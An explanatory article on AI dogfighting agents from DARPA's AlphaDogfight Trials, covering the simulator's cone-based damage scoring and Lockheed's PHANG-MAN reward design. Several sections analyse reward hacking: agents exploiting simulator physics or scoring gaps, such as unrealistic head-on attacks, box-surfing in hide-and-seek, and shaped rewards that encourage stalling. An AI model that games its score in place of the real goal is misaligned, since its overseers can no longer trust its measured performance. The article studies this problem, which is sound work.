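# AI air combat agents trained in simulation, from the AlphaDogfight Trials to flight tests

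## Dogfights, reinforcement learning and what it means to exploit a simulator

An AI air combat agent is a program that flies a fighter aircraft against an opponent and picks its own maneuvers. Such agents drew wide attention in August 2020, when one beat a US Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator at the end of a contest called the AlphaDogfight Trials. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the trials as the prelude to Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a program it had begun in 2019. Agents from ACE later flew the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16, with safety pilots aboard. By April 2026, AI agents on the X-62A were using the aircraft's own infrared sensor to intercept a live target.

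These agents learned to fight in simulation, so their skill depends on the simulator. If a simulated fight differs from a real one in a way that helps the agent win, the agent will tend to learn to exploit the difference. Judging how much this matters takes some knowledge of how pilots fight with guns and how a program learns from a score.

### From the merge to the kill

A dogfight is a fight between aircraft close enough for the pilots to see each other. Dogfights have become uncommon, and BigDATAwire's *AI Enlisted for Air Combat Training* (2019) noted that there had been few since the Gulf War of the early 1990s. Pilots still train for them because an enemy may survive missiles fired at long range, a pilot may notice the enemy late, or a pilot may have to identify an aircraft by eye before shooting. Navy Flight Manuals' *Air Combat Maneuvering* lists all three as ways a fighter can end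 up at the merge, the moment when two opposing aircraft pass each other.

If two fighters pass nose to nose at similar speeds, neither has an advantage, and both pilots turn to point their nose at the other. A fighter's gun fires forward, so aiming it means pointing the whole aircraft. Pilots usually shoot from behind, where the attacker flies in roughly the same direction as the target, the distance between them changes slowly, and the target's gun points away from the attacker. They describe the attacker's position with the aspect angle, which is measured in degrees from the target's tail, as VNFAWING's *Introduction to Air Combat* explains. The angle is 0° when the attacker is directly behind the target and 180° when it is directly in front.

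Getting behind a turning opponent depends mostly on where the attacker points and when. An attacker can point behind the opponent (lag pursuit), straight at it (pure pursuit) or ahead of it (lead pursuit). A gunshot needs lead because the bullets take time to arrive. But lead also puts the two aircraft close to a collision course, and an attacker who is too fast at that point may lose the advantage entirely, according to Fighter Sweep, a website on fighter aviation. In the method given in Navy Flight Manuals, the attacker enters the opponent's turning circle in lag pursuit and only then turns as hard as the aircraft allows to point its nose at the opponent. An attacker who pulls lead too early may get a quick shot at a high angle and then overshoot, while lagging too far back gives the opponent room to turn and face the attacker.

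The attacker aims for the control zone, a region behind the opponent's tail. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the area from which a pilot can counter any defensive maneuver and keep the controlling position. From there the attacker can close at a measured rate and take a steady, low-angle shot. The defender turns hard enough to make the attacker's job difficult and hopes for a mistake. According to Fighter Sweep, a perfect defense still loses to a perfect attack, so the defender's best hope is to force an overshoot. Pilots call these standard turns and positions basic fighter maneuvers, and Naval Air Training Command's *Basic Fighter Maneuvering Section Engaged Maneuvering* (2016) divides them into offensive, defensive and "high-aspect" stages.

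A pilot could skip most of this and shoot head-on as the aircraft close, but would have little time to do it. Two fighters flying at 450 knots each approach one another at about 1,500 feet per second, so an attacker who opens fire at 3,000 feet has less than two seconds before the two are 500 feet apart. In that time the attacker has to hold the aim and avoid a collision.

### Why practice fights have rules

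The services restrict practice dogfights to keep both pilots safe. The US Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022) requires fighters to stay at least 500 feet apart in most daytime air-to-air training and sets a floor of 5,000 feet above the ground for unlimited maneuvering. Pilots must assume that their adversaries cannot see them and may act unpredictably. When a dangerous situation develops, a "knock-it-off" call stops the whole exercise.

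One rule that bears directly on the agents requires an attacker to break off any gun attack at more than 135° of aspect inside 9,000 feet. Hunt estimates in *Welcome to the future of air combat* that effective gun range is only about 3,000 feet, so in practice the rule removes the head-on gun attack from training. The rule's figures come from the November 2022 edition, which replaced the US Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2020), dated the month before the AlphaDogfight finals.

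### Learning from a score

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions maximize a numerical reward. The trained program is called the agent, and the rule it uses to choose actions based on its observations is called its policy.

Suppose an agent flies a simulated fighter and each second can turn left, turn right or hold its course. A target flies straight and level nearby. The agent observes the target's distance and direction, including θ, the angle between its own nose and the line to the target. It earns 1 point for each second in which the target is in gun range and θ is below 5°. Five such seconds destroy the target and end the fight, which otherwise stops after 300 seconds. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T], where r_t is the reward in second t and T is the last second of the fight.

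At the start the policy is close to random and most fights earn no points. Occasionally a lucky series of turns earns one, and the learning algorithm makes the actions that led to it more probable. Over many fights the agent learns to turn toward the target reliably. While learning, it has to keep trying actions that look worse, in case they lead to better results. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a trade-off between exploration and exploitation. "Exploitation" there means using what the agent already knows, which is unrelated to exploiting a simulator.

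Success in a realistic dogfight takes a narrow pointing angle at close range, and Pope and colleagues observe that an agent with no other feedback might never see a reward. Reward shaping addresses this by adding intermediate rewards. In the example, the designer could add a bonus of 0.1 × (1 − θ/180) points per second. Turning the nose from 90° off the target to 60° off then raises the bonus from 0.05 to about 0.067, so the agent can learn from its first good turn.

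That bonus also makes never attacking score far higher than winning quickly. An agent that destroys the target within a minute earns 5 points for the gun attack and at most 6 for pointing, while an agent that stays out of range for the full 300 seconds with its nose on the target earns close to 30. The best policy is to trail the target for nearly five minutes and destroy it in the last few seconds, for about 35 points. A designer could avoid this by rewarding changes in θ instead of θ itself, since gains and losses would then cancel over the fight. But shaped rewards in general are prone to encouraging unintended behavior, according to DeMay and colleagues, whose laboratory at Johns Hopkins University built the AlphaDogfight simulator. They add that shaping can keep an agent from finding the best policy, because the developer has written part of the solution in advance.

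An agent's training opponent also affects what it learns. An agent that trains only against a target flying straight learns to chase targets that fly straight. In self-play, it trains against current and earlier versions of itself, so the opposition improves as it does. DeMay and colleagues kept a store of frozen past agents, had the newest one fight them (more often the stronger ones), and added it to the store once it won often enough. The variety was meant to keep an agent from overfitting to one adversary. It could not correct flaws in the simulator, though, because both sides of a self-play fight fly under the same physics and scoring rule, and any counter that one side learns to the other's trick has only worked in that simulator.

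### Exploiting the simulator

An agent exploits a simulator when it scores well by relying on something true of the simulator or its scoring rule but not of real combat. The agent doesn't need to intend this, because the learning algorithm makes any behavior that scores well more likely, whether the score comes from a good turn or a bug.

Sometimes the agent relies on an error in the modeled physics or in the numerical method that advances the simulation through time. The clearest public example is a game of hide-and-seek in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI used self-play to train teams of simulated hiders and seekers among movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters and lock the ramps in place. Some seekers then learned to climb onto a box, take hold of it and "surf" it across the floor to the shelter,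 which would be impossible with a real box. It worked because the simulator let agents apply a force to themselves even when they weren't standing on the ground. Similarly, a flight simulator that overstated lift in very tight turns would let a fighter agent make turns that no F-16 can fly.

A simulator can also have sound physics but a scoring rule that ignores a real danger or limit. The AlphaDogfight simulator counted damage whenever the opponent was within a set distance in a narrow cone ahead of the attacker's nose, and Pope and colleagues note that the agent was not actually taking shots. Under such a rule, an attacker cannot run out of ammunition. If a rule also did not penalize near-collisions, an agent trained to maximize its score would accept passes that a pilot would refuse as too dangerous.

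Agents in the trials also received state information that no real aircraft would have: the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, with no sensor noise. DeMay and colleagues themselves list this among the contest's unrealistic features, and Hunt points out that an agent in a real aircraft would lack such perfect vision in every direction. Human pilots have to twist in their seats to keep an opponent in view, and they lose sight of it often enough that the US Air Force prescribes a radio call for it, "no joy".

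Distinguishing these cases matters in practice because they need different repairs. A better flight model would still leave the agent with perfect knowledge of its opponent, and adding sensor noise would not supply a missing collision penalty. A tactic can also depend on several flaws at once. A head-on gun attack, for example, might work only if the agent knows the opponent's exact position and the scoring ignores the danger of ramming it. The most direct way to test whether a tactic depends on a particular feature of the simulator is to correct only that feature and run the fights again. If the tactic still wins, it did not depend on that feature.

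An agent that breaks a peacetime training rule in a simulator is not necessarily relying on anything false about combat. The rule against head-on gun attacks exists to keep pilots alive in practice, but a pilot in a real war might well take the shot, so a simulator that forbade it could be less realistic. The danger behind the rule remains in wartime, however, because two aircraft closing at 1,500 feet per second can still collide. The training ban is therefore weak evidence that the agent exploited the simulator, but there would be strong evidence if the simulator made the attack too safe or too accurate.

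Exploitation also differs from the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how an agent performs in simulation and in a real aircraft. An agent trained on a model whose controls respond instantly may overcorrect in a jet whose controls lag. It then flies worse in the jet, even though it gained nothing from the model's error in simulation. An agent can also exploit a simulator without a gap appearing. If a flight test scores simulated gunshots by the same cone as the simulator did, an agent that exploits the cone will do just as well in the air.

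### Earlier programs and DARPA's choice

Automated air combat is much older than these agents. In the 1950s Rufus Isaacs, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, analyzed pursuit games, in which a pursuer and an evader each choose the best move against the other. By the 1980s researchers were writing rules that matched maneuvers to the relative positions of two aircraft, as Burgin and Sidor did for NASA in *Rule-Based Air Combat Simulation* (1988). ALPHA, a 2016 agent from the company Psibernetix, used fuzzy logic, in which a condition such as "close" can be partly true, and tuned its rules by a process modeled on evolution. Digital Trends' *Tactical AI beats a US Air Force colonel in a dogfighting simulation* (2016) reported that ALPHA repeatedly shot down Gene Lee, a retired Air Force colonel, who never shot it down. Psibernetix said that ALPHA won even with handicaps to its speed, turning,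 missiles and sensors. Pope and colleagues surveyed earlier agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, and most of these either chose among ready-made maneuvers or flew in crude simulators.

DARPA chose the dogfight although it expected dogfights to be rare in future, as its *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019) stated. It did so partly because a dogfight has a clear objective and a measurable outcome, and the aircraft's physical limits bound what either side can do. DeMay and colleagues add that its fixed rules convert easily into rewards and that the simulation ran much faster than real time. These features suit reinforcement learning, but they also make the scoring rule very important, because the agent learns nothing about the parts of combat that the rule leaves out. Hunt lists missiles, radar, wingmen and fuel concerns among the omissions, and defends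 them as the usual way to keep an experiment interpretable.

The larger reason was that DARPA wanted software to earn trust the same way new fighter pilots do, by learning basic fighter maneuvers before taking on harder missions. Dan Javorsek, the Air Force officer who managed ACE, said after the finals that the goal had been to earn fighter pilots' respect (DARPA, 2020). DARPA planned to start with one-on-one fights in simulation, then move to small unmanned aircraft and finally to full-size ones, raising the difficulty only once pilots trusted what they had seen. It opened the first step, the AlphaDogfight Trials, to small companies and academics with little defense experience, and Javorsek hoped to attract developers from the air combat simulation and gaming communities.

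## The AlphaDogfight simulator and its scoring rule, 2019–2020

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator in which the agents fought. According to DeMay and colleagues, APL assembled much of it from open-source software to meet DARPA's schedule. The simulator modeled an aircraft's flight in detail but barely modeled its gun.

### How the simulated aircraft flew

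The flight model came from JSBSim, an open-source program. At each time step of the simulation, JSBSim takes the control settings, calculates the forces from the air, the engine and gravity, and updates the aircraft's position, speed and attitude. A simulated fighter can therefore stall, slip sideways or lose speed in a hard turn. A free package, gym-jsbsim, already linked JSBSim to the kind of interface that reinforcement learning programs use, but it handled only one aircraft. APL extended it so that two could fight, and added software to display the result.

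Pope and colleagues, who competed for Lockheed Martin, write that JSBSim is generally considered very accurate. Its accuracy for a given aircraft depends on the data describing that aircraft, and APL used open-source aircraft models. DARPA (2019) described the first model, an F-15C, as the public, unclassified version from the flight simulator FlightGear.

An agent acted 50 times per simulated second, each time setting the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle, which a pilot would control with the stick, pedals and throttle lever. Before each action, it received noise-free information about both aircraft. According to Pope and colleagues, this included position, speed and attitude, as well as the opponent's remaining health, whether the opponent was in the agent's line of fire, and the opponent's angle of attack, which is the angle between the direction an aircraft points and the direction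 it moves.

A pilot has to infer most of what an opponent is doing by eye. Major Justin Lee, an F-35 instructor, calls this the most difficult part of a dogfight in Sandboxx News' *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT*. Pilots watch for tiny changes in the direction of the opponent's lift, which foreshadow its next move. The agents could work out the same changes from exact numbers. Brett Darcey, vice president of Heron Systems, the company whose agent won the trials, conceded this advantage in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020) and said the point had been to show that the technology was ready to be taken seriously.

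The fights were also sensitive to very small numerical differences. Pope and colleagues found that the same agent, starting from the same position, could win on one type of graphics processor and lose on another. Its outputs differed by about 0.000001, probably because the processors rounded numbers differently, but the differences compounded 50 times a second. A single fight is therefore weak evidence about which of two closely matched agents is better. To limit these differences, the team cut the agent's inputs to six decimal places and its actions to two.

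### A cone in place of a gun

The simulator projected a cone with an aperture of 2° from the nose of each aircraft. An aircraft lost health while it was in its opponent's weapons engagement zone, the part of the cone between 500 and 3,000 feet from the opponent. The outer limit agrees with Hunt's estimate of effective gun range, and the inner limit agrees with the separation that the US Air Force requires in training, though APL may have chosen them for other reasons.

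If d is the distance between the aircraft in feet, the rate of damage was

(3000 − d)/2500 units per second, for 500 ≤ d ≤ 3000,

and zero at any other distance. Distance was the only variable, so a second of accurate aim from in front did as much damage as a second from behind.

A 2° aperture should mean that the opponent could be up to 1° off the nose in any direction. Two details support this reading. Pope and colleagues set the threshold in their own reward for gun attacks at 1°, and Ben Bell, an engineer at Heron, told Sandboxx News that the agent had to keep its opponent in a "one degree cone". On that reading, the allowed error at a given distance is d × tan 1°:

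| Distance (feet) | Damage per second | Allowed aiming error (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.0 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 17 |
| 2,000 | 0.4 | 35 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 52 |

An F-16's wingspan is about 33 feet, so an attacker 1,000 feet away had to point its nose at a spot within roughly half a wingspan of the opponent's center.

An agent won when its opponent's health reached zero, either through accumulated damage or immediately if the opponent dropped below the minimum altitude of 1,000 feet, called the hard deck. If neither aircraft had lost after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw. Before entering their agent in the finals, Pope and colleagues tested it in 300 fights against three opponents. It won 191 and drew 52. Of the wins, 183 came from gun damage and 8 from the opponent dropping below the hard deck.

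The environment also provided a reward for the learning algorithm, based only on the damage an agent dealt. The teams added their own reward terms for factors such as position and altitude. The win rule treated all wins equally, regardless of how much health the winner had left.

### The value of a head-on pass

Suppose two fighters approach nose to nose with a combined closing speed of 1,500 feet per second. They cross the 2,500 feet of the zone in 1.67 seconds, which gives an agent about 83 chances to correct its aim. The damage rate climbs evenly from 0 to 1 unit per second as the distance shrinks, so it averages 0.5. An attacker whose aim holds the whole way does 0.83 units of damage. For any constant closing speed v, in feet per second, the total is

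(1/v) × ∫ (3000 − d)/2500 dd, from d = 500 to d = 3000, which equals 1250/v.

An attacker following its opponent at a steady 2,000 feet does 0.4 units of damage per second, so it needs about 2.1 seconds of unbroken tracking to do the same amount.

An attacker closing from behind at 100 feet per second would have 25 seconds in the zone, worth 12.5 units if it kept its aim, so the formula itself did not favor frontal attacks. But the attacker would first have to outmaneuver an opponent that was trying to stop it. When a fight began with the two aircraft facing each other, both had a chance to attack head-on within seconds, without having to outmaneuver the other first.

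In a head-on pass, if both aircraft have their noses on target, they lose health at the same rate, and the one that keeps its aim longer gains the advantage. If one turns away at 1,500 feet, each has done 0.30 units of damage, but an opponent that keeps its nose on the turning aircraft down to 500 feet can do another 0.53. Turning away could still make sense if it led to a better position for the next exchange, but the agent would have to make up the difference in damage.

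The significance of 0.83 units of damage depends on each aircraft's starting health, which Pope and colleagues do not give. It was probably about one unit or less, because Heron's agent sometimes defeated an opponent in a single pass in the finals, according to Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale*, and a pass would have to be slower than 1,250 feet per second to do more than one unit of damage. However, Pope and colleagues also mention training fights that ended a single step after the first gun attack, although their formula allows at most 0.02 units of damage per step. Either those aircraft were already nearly destroyed, or damage accumulated faster than the formula implies.

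### What the score left out

Several parts of a real gun attack were missing, and they did not all make the head-on attack easier.

The simulator's most obvious simplification was unlimited ammunition. A real F-16 carries about 500 rounds, enough for roughly five seconds of fire, and one full head-on pass would use about a third of them. That limit would rule out endless passes, but it would hardly matter to an agent that usually won in one or two.

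The simulator also ignored the bullets' flight time. A round leaves an F-16's gun at roughly 3,400 feet per second relative to the aircraft and takes about a quarter of a second to reach a target 1,000 feet ahead. A target crossing the attacker's nose at 450 knots moves nearly 200 feet in that time. An attacker that aimed far enough ahead to hit it with real bullets would have scored nothing in the simulator, because the target would have been about 11° off the nose. This made crossing shots unrealistic but affected head-on attacks much less. An aircraft flying straight at the attacker barely moves across the attacker's line of sight, so the attacker needs to aim only slightly ahead of it, although a sudden turn could still carry the target clear of rounds already in the air.

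Real rounds also spread out as they travel. Once the pattern is wider than the target, doubling the distance spreads the rounds over four times the area, which cuts the expected hits to about a quarter. The formula only halved the damage between 1,000 and 2,000 feet, from 0.8 to 0.4 units per second. If the declining rate was meant to represent this spread, it overstated the damage from long shots. An attacker with the opponent in the zone also always did exactly the stated damage, whereas a real burst might miss altogether or destroy the target with a few rounds.

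The apparent lack of a collision rule was probably the omission that helped head-on attacks most directly. Two aircraft that keep aiming at each other through the damage zone are flying almost straight at each other, and at 500 feet they have a third of a second to avoid colliding. Gun damage stopped at that distance, so an agent gained nothing by going closer, but the scoring apparently did not penalize it for doing so. Pope and colleagues list the time limit, gun damage and the hard deck as the ways a fight could end, and do not mention collision. They added their own penalty for flying too close, but it applied to an agent chasing from behind and was meant to discourage overshooting. The software could still have had a collision rule that they did not mention. *TempFuser* (2023), which trained an F-16 agent in the simulator DCS, did have such a rule and ended a fight whenever the two aircraft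 hit each other.

An attacker that destroys an aircraft 500 feet ahead of it in a head-on pass may also have to fly through the debris. In the simulator, the fight ended as soon as one aircraft's health reached zero, so the winner never had to survive the debris or get home. The agent could observe how much fuel it had, but no rule required it to save any.

The agents could aim this precisely because the simulator gave them the opponent's exact position. At 1,000 feet, a sideways error of 20 feet in the opponent's estimated position would put the nose outside the allowed 1°, and a real sensor might also deliver its estimate late. Exact positions helped in every kind of attack, but especially in a head-on pass, where the attacker has less than two seconds to correct a bad estimate, far less time than one settled behind its opponent. Collision and sensing therefore matter most in judging whether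 the head-on attack exploited the simulator.

Scoring gunfire by zone remained common after the trials. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also used JSBSim, and gave an aircraft an 80% chance of being destroyed at every step it spent in the opponent's zone. Its simulation ran at 100 steps per second, so an aircraft had less than a 1% chance of surviving three steps, or 0.03 seconds, there. Under APL's rule, by contrast, an attacker had to hold its aim for a second or more to do serious damage.

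### The teams, their practice opponents and the first trials

DARPA chose eight teams in August 2019, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials Competition, Final Round* (2020). They were Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. Lockheed was one of the world's largest defense contractors, while Heron had about 30 employees. Some teams proposed systems of hand-written rules, and others relied entirely on machine learning. There was no prize money, and the "grand prize", as DARPA called it, was the chance to fight a human pilot at the end.

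APL also wrote practice opponents, which it gave to the teams before the first trial and kept improving. DeMay and colleagues describe four levels of difficulty. The simplest, Zombie, flew straight and level at a fixed speed, like a cruise missile, and did not react to the aircraft attacking it. It served partly to check that commands passed through the simulator correctly. Rosie changed altitude and speed slightly on a timer.

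BUD FSM was the first of the four that responded to the fight. FSM stands for "finite-state machine", a program that sorts each situation into one of a few categories and carries out the response written for that category. For example, if such an opponent detected an attacker closing from behind, it might slow down sharply to make the attacker overshoot. APL intended BUD FSM to resemble a novice pilot.

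AlphaMav0, the most advanced, stood in for an expert. APL trained it by self-play without human input, using the store of frozen past agents, and estimated each version's skill with the chess Elo system. To avoid depending on shaped rewards, APL used curriculum learning, in which an agent starts with an easier task and moves closer to the full fight each time it wins often enough. DeMay and colleagues write that a good curriculum can make reward shaping unnecessary, although someone still has to design the sequence of tasks.

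The first trial, an exhibition, took place at APL in Maryland on November 19–21, 2019. The teams' agents flew simulated F-15s against APL's opponents, and APL tested the simulator at scale. For the second trial, on January 28–30, 2020, APL switched the aircraft to the F-16 and provided harder opponents, and the teams were ranked for the first time. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Final Event Moved to August* (2020) explains that the change of aircraft was meant to bring the trials closer to ACE and to show that the approach would work for more than one aircraft. DeMay and colleagues judged that by then, about four months after the program began, the leading agents were flying something that resembled basic fighter maneuvers.

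In both trials the agents fought only APL's opponents. This was a limited test of any tactic, because a Zombie does not defend itself and BUD FSM could respond only in ways its programmers had anticipated. The pandemic delayed the finals, which DARPA had planned for spring 2020 in Las Vegas, and APL used the time to add a virtual event on May 18. There the teams' agents fought one another in a round robin, so each faced rivals that had also learned to aim. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Go Virtual for Final Event* (2020) mentions another virtual scrimmage in July.

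Darcey told Overt Defense that Heron had a large lead at the original April date, but then plateaued during the delay while several rivals worked out what it had already learned. He was not sure Heron would have won if the finals had taken place in June or July.

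## How the agents learned to fight

The best-documented agent from the trials is PHANG-MAN, Lockheed Martin's entry, which finished second. Its developers, Pope and colleagues, published its reward terms, training opponents and the results of earlier versions. Heron Systems, whose agent won, described its method only in interviews and a public question-and-answer session. Both agents learned to attack head-on, and PHANG-MAN's rewards largely explain why.

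### Soft actor-critic

PHANG-MAN learned with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that makes exploration part of the goal of training. It searches for the policy π that maximizes

Σ E[ r_t + α H(π(· | s_t)) ],

where r_t is the reward at step t, s_t is the situation the agent observes, and H is the entropy of the policy in that situation. Entropy measures how unpredictable the agent's choice of action is. An agent that turns left or right with equal probability has an entropy of 0.69, one that turns left nine times out of ten has 0.33, and one that always turns left has zero. The number α, called the temperature, sets how much entropy counts compared with reward.

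For a single choice, the best policy under this objective picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(r/α). If α is 0.1 and turning left earns 0.1 points more than turning right, the agent should turn left about 73% of the time. If turning left earns 0.5 points more, it should do so more than 99% of the time. The agent therefore experiments less as the difference in reward between actions grows.

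The algorithm trains two kinds of neural network. The critic estimates how much reward will eventually follow an action, and the actor, or policy, shifts toward actions that the critic rates highly. Both learn from stored experience, so the algorithm can reuse each simulated fight many times. Lockheed needed this reuse because JSBSim required a lot of computing. A rented machine with 64 processor cores and eight graphics processors could run only 21 fights at once, and some policies took a month to reach their best performance.

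### Three policies and a selector

PHANG-MAN contains three "low-level" policies, each able to fly a whole fight alone. All three set the flight controls and throttle 50 times per second. The Control Zone policy works its way behind the opponent and stays there. The Aggressive Shooter goes for the gun attacks that do the most damage, even if they expose it to a counterattack. The Conservative Shooter focuses on keeping the opponent in its sights, even at ranges where its gun does little damage.

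A fourth policy, the selector, decides ten times a second which of the three has control. It produces a number for each, and the policy with the highest number flies the aircraft for the next five steps. Lockheed trained the low-level policies first and then froze them, so the selector didn't have to learn to use policies that were still changing.

This arrangement also let the agent take account of events further ahead. In both layers, a reward loses 1% of its value with each step of delay. For a low-level policy, which takes 50 steps per second, a gun attack ten seconds away is worth less than 1% of an immediate one. For the selector, which takes ten steps per second, the same attack is worth about 37%. An F-16 needs roughly ten seconds to turn around, so the shot at the end of a long turn gives a low-level policy little incentive to begin it. The policy needs a more immediate reward for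 being in a good position.

Pope and colleagues found that the selector won at least as often as the best single policy against every opponent, and much more often against many of them. It also used the three policies in different proportions depending on the opponent.

### How the shooters learned to attack head-on

Most of PHANG-MAN's reward terms depend on two angles. The angle θ is between the agent's nose and the line to the opponent, and the aspect angle φ is measured from the opponent's tail. Dividing each by 180° gives θ̄ and φ̄, which range from 0 to 1.

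The Control Zone policy's main term for position was

(θ̄ − 2) · S(φ̄) − θ̄ + 1,

where S(φ̄) = 1/(1 + e^(−18(φ̄ − 0.5))) acts as a smooth switch. It is close to 0 when the agent is behind the opponent and close to 1 when the agent is in front. Behind the opponent, the whole expression reduces to 1 − θ̄, so the agent earns the most by pointing straight at the opponent's tail. In front of the opponent it comes to −1, wherever the agent points.

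For the two shooters, Lockheed replaced this term with −θ̄^(4/9), which omits the aspect angle. The exponent makes the last few degrees of aiming count for more. Improving the aim from 10° to 1° gains about 0.18 points per step, while a penalty proportional to θ would give 0.05.

| Situation | Control Zone term | Shooter term |
|---|---|---|
| Agent behind the opponent, aiming at it | +1 | 0 |
| Agent directly to the side, aiming at it | 0 | 0 |
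| The two aircraft nose to nose | −1 | 0 |
| Opponent behind the agent, aiming at it | −1 | −1 |

The shooter term has a maximum value of zero, so a shooter scored as well nose to nose as from behind. Pope and colleagues write that the shooters learned to attack from all sides, including head-on, because their reward did not depend on the aspect angle. Under the Control Zone term, by contrast, a nose-to-nose position scored as badly as having an opponent on one's tail.

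The remaining reward terms were similar across the three policies. Each policy earned up to 3 or 4 points per step for holding the opponent within 1° of its nose at a useful range, and lost a similar amount when the opponent did the same to it. Each also lost up to 4 points per step for flying below about 1,300 feet, a penalty that kept it clear of the hard deck at 1,000 feet. The Control Zone policy also earned a reward for closing in from behind. Because its gun reward was larger than its penalty for being in front, even this policy could gain points overall from a head-on attack on an opponent that wasn't aiming back.

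Many later developers have continued to reward agents for getting behind the opponent. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) made the reward for a kill depend on the angle to the opponent, since facing its tail is a favorable position for shooting. *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (2026) combined a reward for destroying the opponent with "tail-chase" shaping, in an F-16 simulation that also used JSBSim. Such rewards steer an agent toward the tactics pilots use, but they don't change the simulator. If its scoring rule makes head-on attacks too effective, the agent only has less incentive to discover this flaw.

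### Side effects of the shaped rewards

DeMay and colleagues warned that shaped rewards are prone to encouraging unintended behavior, and PHANG-MAN's match against Heron's agent fits that warning. In head-on passes, PHANG-MAN tended to break off inside about 800 feet to set up a better position for the next exchange, while Heron's agent kept its nose on target. Under the simulator's formula, about 23% of the damage available in a pass at constant closing speed comes between 800 and 500 feet.

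Pope and colleagues suspect that a training shortcut caused this. Fights often ended so soon after the first gun attack that the shooters got little practice in range, so the team gave both aircraft ten times their normal health. A single exchange then rarely decided the fight, so it made sense to prepare for the next one. The team had also left the opponent's health out of the agent's inputs, although the simulator supplied it. PHANG-MAN therefore couldn't tell when a little more damage would win, and the team concluded that they had inadvertently trained it to give away near victories.

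Their published formulas suggest another cause. The reward for a gun attack was at full strength only between roughly 1,000 and 2,900 feet. At 800 feet it had dropped to about 2% of that, even though an attack from there did nearly the maximum damage in the simulator. The penalty for being in the opponent's sights stayed at full strength down to about 400 feet. An agent in a nose-to-nose pass at 800 feet therefore received the full penalty and almost no reward for its own attack, which favored turning away.

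A second flaw in the selector's gun reward was that it was the same at every distance within its main range, although an attacker at 1,500 feet did damage three times as fast as one at 2,500 feet. Destroying an opponent from 2,500 feet therefore took three times as long and earned about three times as much gun reward, before discounting. Against Heron's agent, PHANG-MAN scored 7% more shots, but from farther away on average and with less damage per shot. At most ranges, the selector's reward counted a shot when the simulator did, but it rewarded time on target rather than damage, so Pope and colleagues' description of it as well aligned with the simulator's scoring is only partly accurate.

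### Comparing versions of PHANG-MAN

It doesn't follow that Lockheed should have removed the shaping. The team built 13 versions of the full agent and tested each in 300 fights, consisting of 50 starting situations flown from both sides against three opponents. The opponents were the first version of PHANG-MAN and the two shooters flying alone, which the team chose because they resembled earlier versions of rival agents. Adding up the results gives the following totals for the later versions:

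| Agent | Selector's reward besides gun terms | Wins | Losses | Draws | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Being behind the opponent, hard deck | 169 | 74 | 57 | 95 |
| 7 | Pointing at the opponent, hard deck | 181 | 70 | 49 | 111 |
| 8 | Same as 7 | 176 | 78 | 46 | 98 |
| 9a | Same as 7 | 185 | 69 | 46 | 116 |
| 9b (submitted) | Same as 7 | 191 | 57 | 52 | 134 |
| 10 | None | 150 | 59 | 91 | 91 |
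| 11a | Same as 7 | 179 | 60 | 61 | 119 |
| 11b | Same as 7 | 184 | 58 | 58 | 126 |

Agent 10's selector earned rewards only for gun geometry, so its rewards were the closest to the simulator's own scoring. It scored 91, against 134 for agent 9b. The two lost almost equally often, but agent 10 won 41 fewer fights and drew 39 more. Over half of the difference in wins came from fights with the Conservative Shooter, which maneuvered hard to stay out of an attacker's sights at any range. One plausible reason is that a selector with only gun rewards gets no feedback during the long stretches when neither aircraft can shoot, so it has more trouble learning to set up the next attack.

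The two agents differed in more than their rewards. Agent 10's Control Zone policy trained for four weeks, and 9b's for three. Lockheed also cut the state and action values of every policy in 9b to a fixed number of decimals, and doesn't mention doing this for agent 10. Agents 11a and 11b are a closer comparison with agent 10, because they used the same three low-level policies and kept the reward terms for pointing and the hard deck. They scored 119 and 126. But Lockheed trained their selectors on a different mix of starting situations, with more of the kind used in the trials, so this comparison doesn't isolate the reward either.

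Chance could also explain part of the gap. If the 300 fights were independent, the difference between two totals would have a standard error of about 19, so the 43-point gap is a little over two standard errors. The team also picked 9b because it scored highest on this same test, so its 134 probably overstates its skill somewhat. Agents 9a and 9b differed by 18 points even though the only difference Lockheed lists between them is a day of training. The results suggest that giving the selector some reward for pointing at the opponent helped, but they are too noisy to show how much. The hard-deck penalty seems to have mattered little at this level. Agent 10, which lacked the penalty, and agent 11b, which had it, each lost three fights by flying too low.

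The change from agent 6 to agent 7 is more relevant to the head-on attack. In agents 1 to 6, the selector lost points for not being behind the opponent. From agent 7 on, except in agent 10, it lost points for not pointing at the opponent. By the end, neither the shooters nor the selector had a reward for getting behind the opponent. The score rose from 95 to 111 with this change, but agent 7 was also the first to combine all three low-level policies, and a 16-point difference could easily be due to chance.

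### Choosing opponents

PHANG-MAN began by fighting easy scripted opponents. Once it won more than half the time, Lockheed added earlier versions of the agent, its low-level policies flying alone, and agents meant to imitate those of other teams. After PHANG-MAN had fought every opponent 100 times, the training program chose opponents based on the agent's last 100 results against each, favoring those it did worst against. Each opponent's share of the fights was kept between 0.2% and 11.7%; with 30 opponents, an equal share would be 3.3%. The easiest opponents still appeared about once in 500 fights, which gave the agent some protection against forgetting how to beat them.

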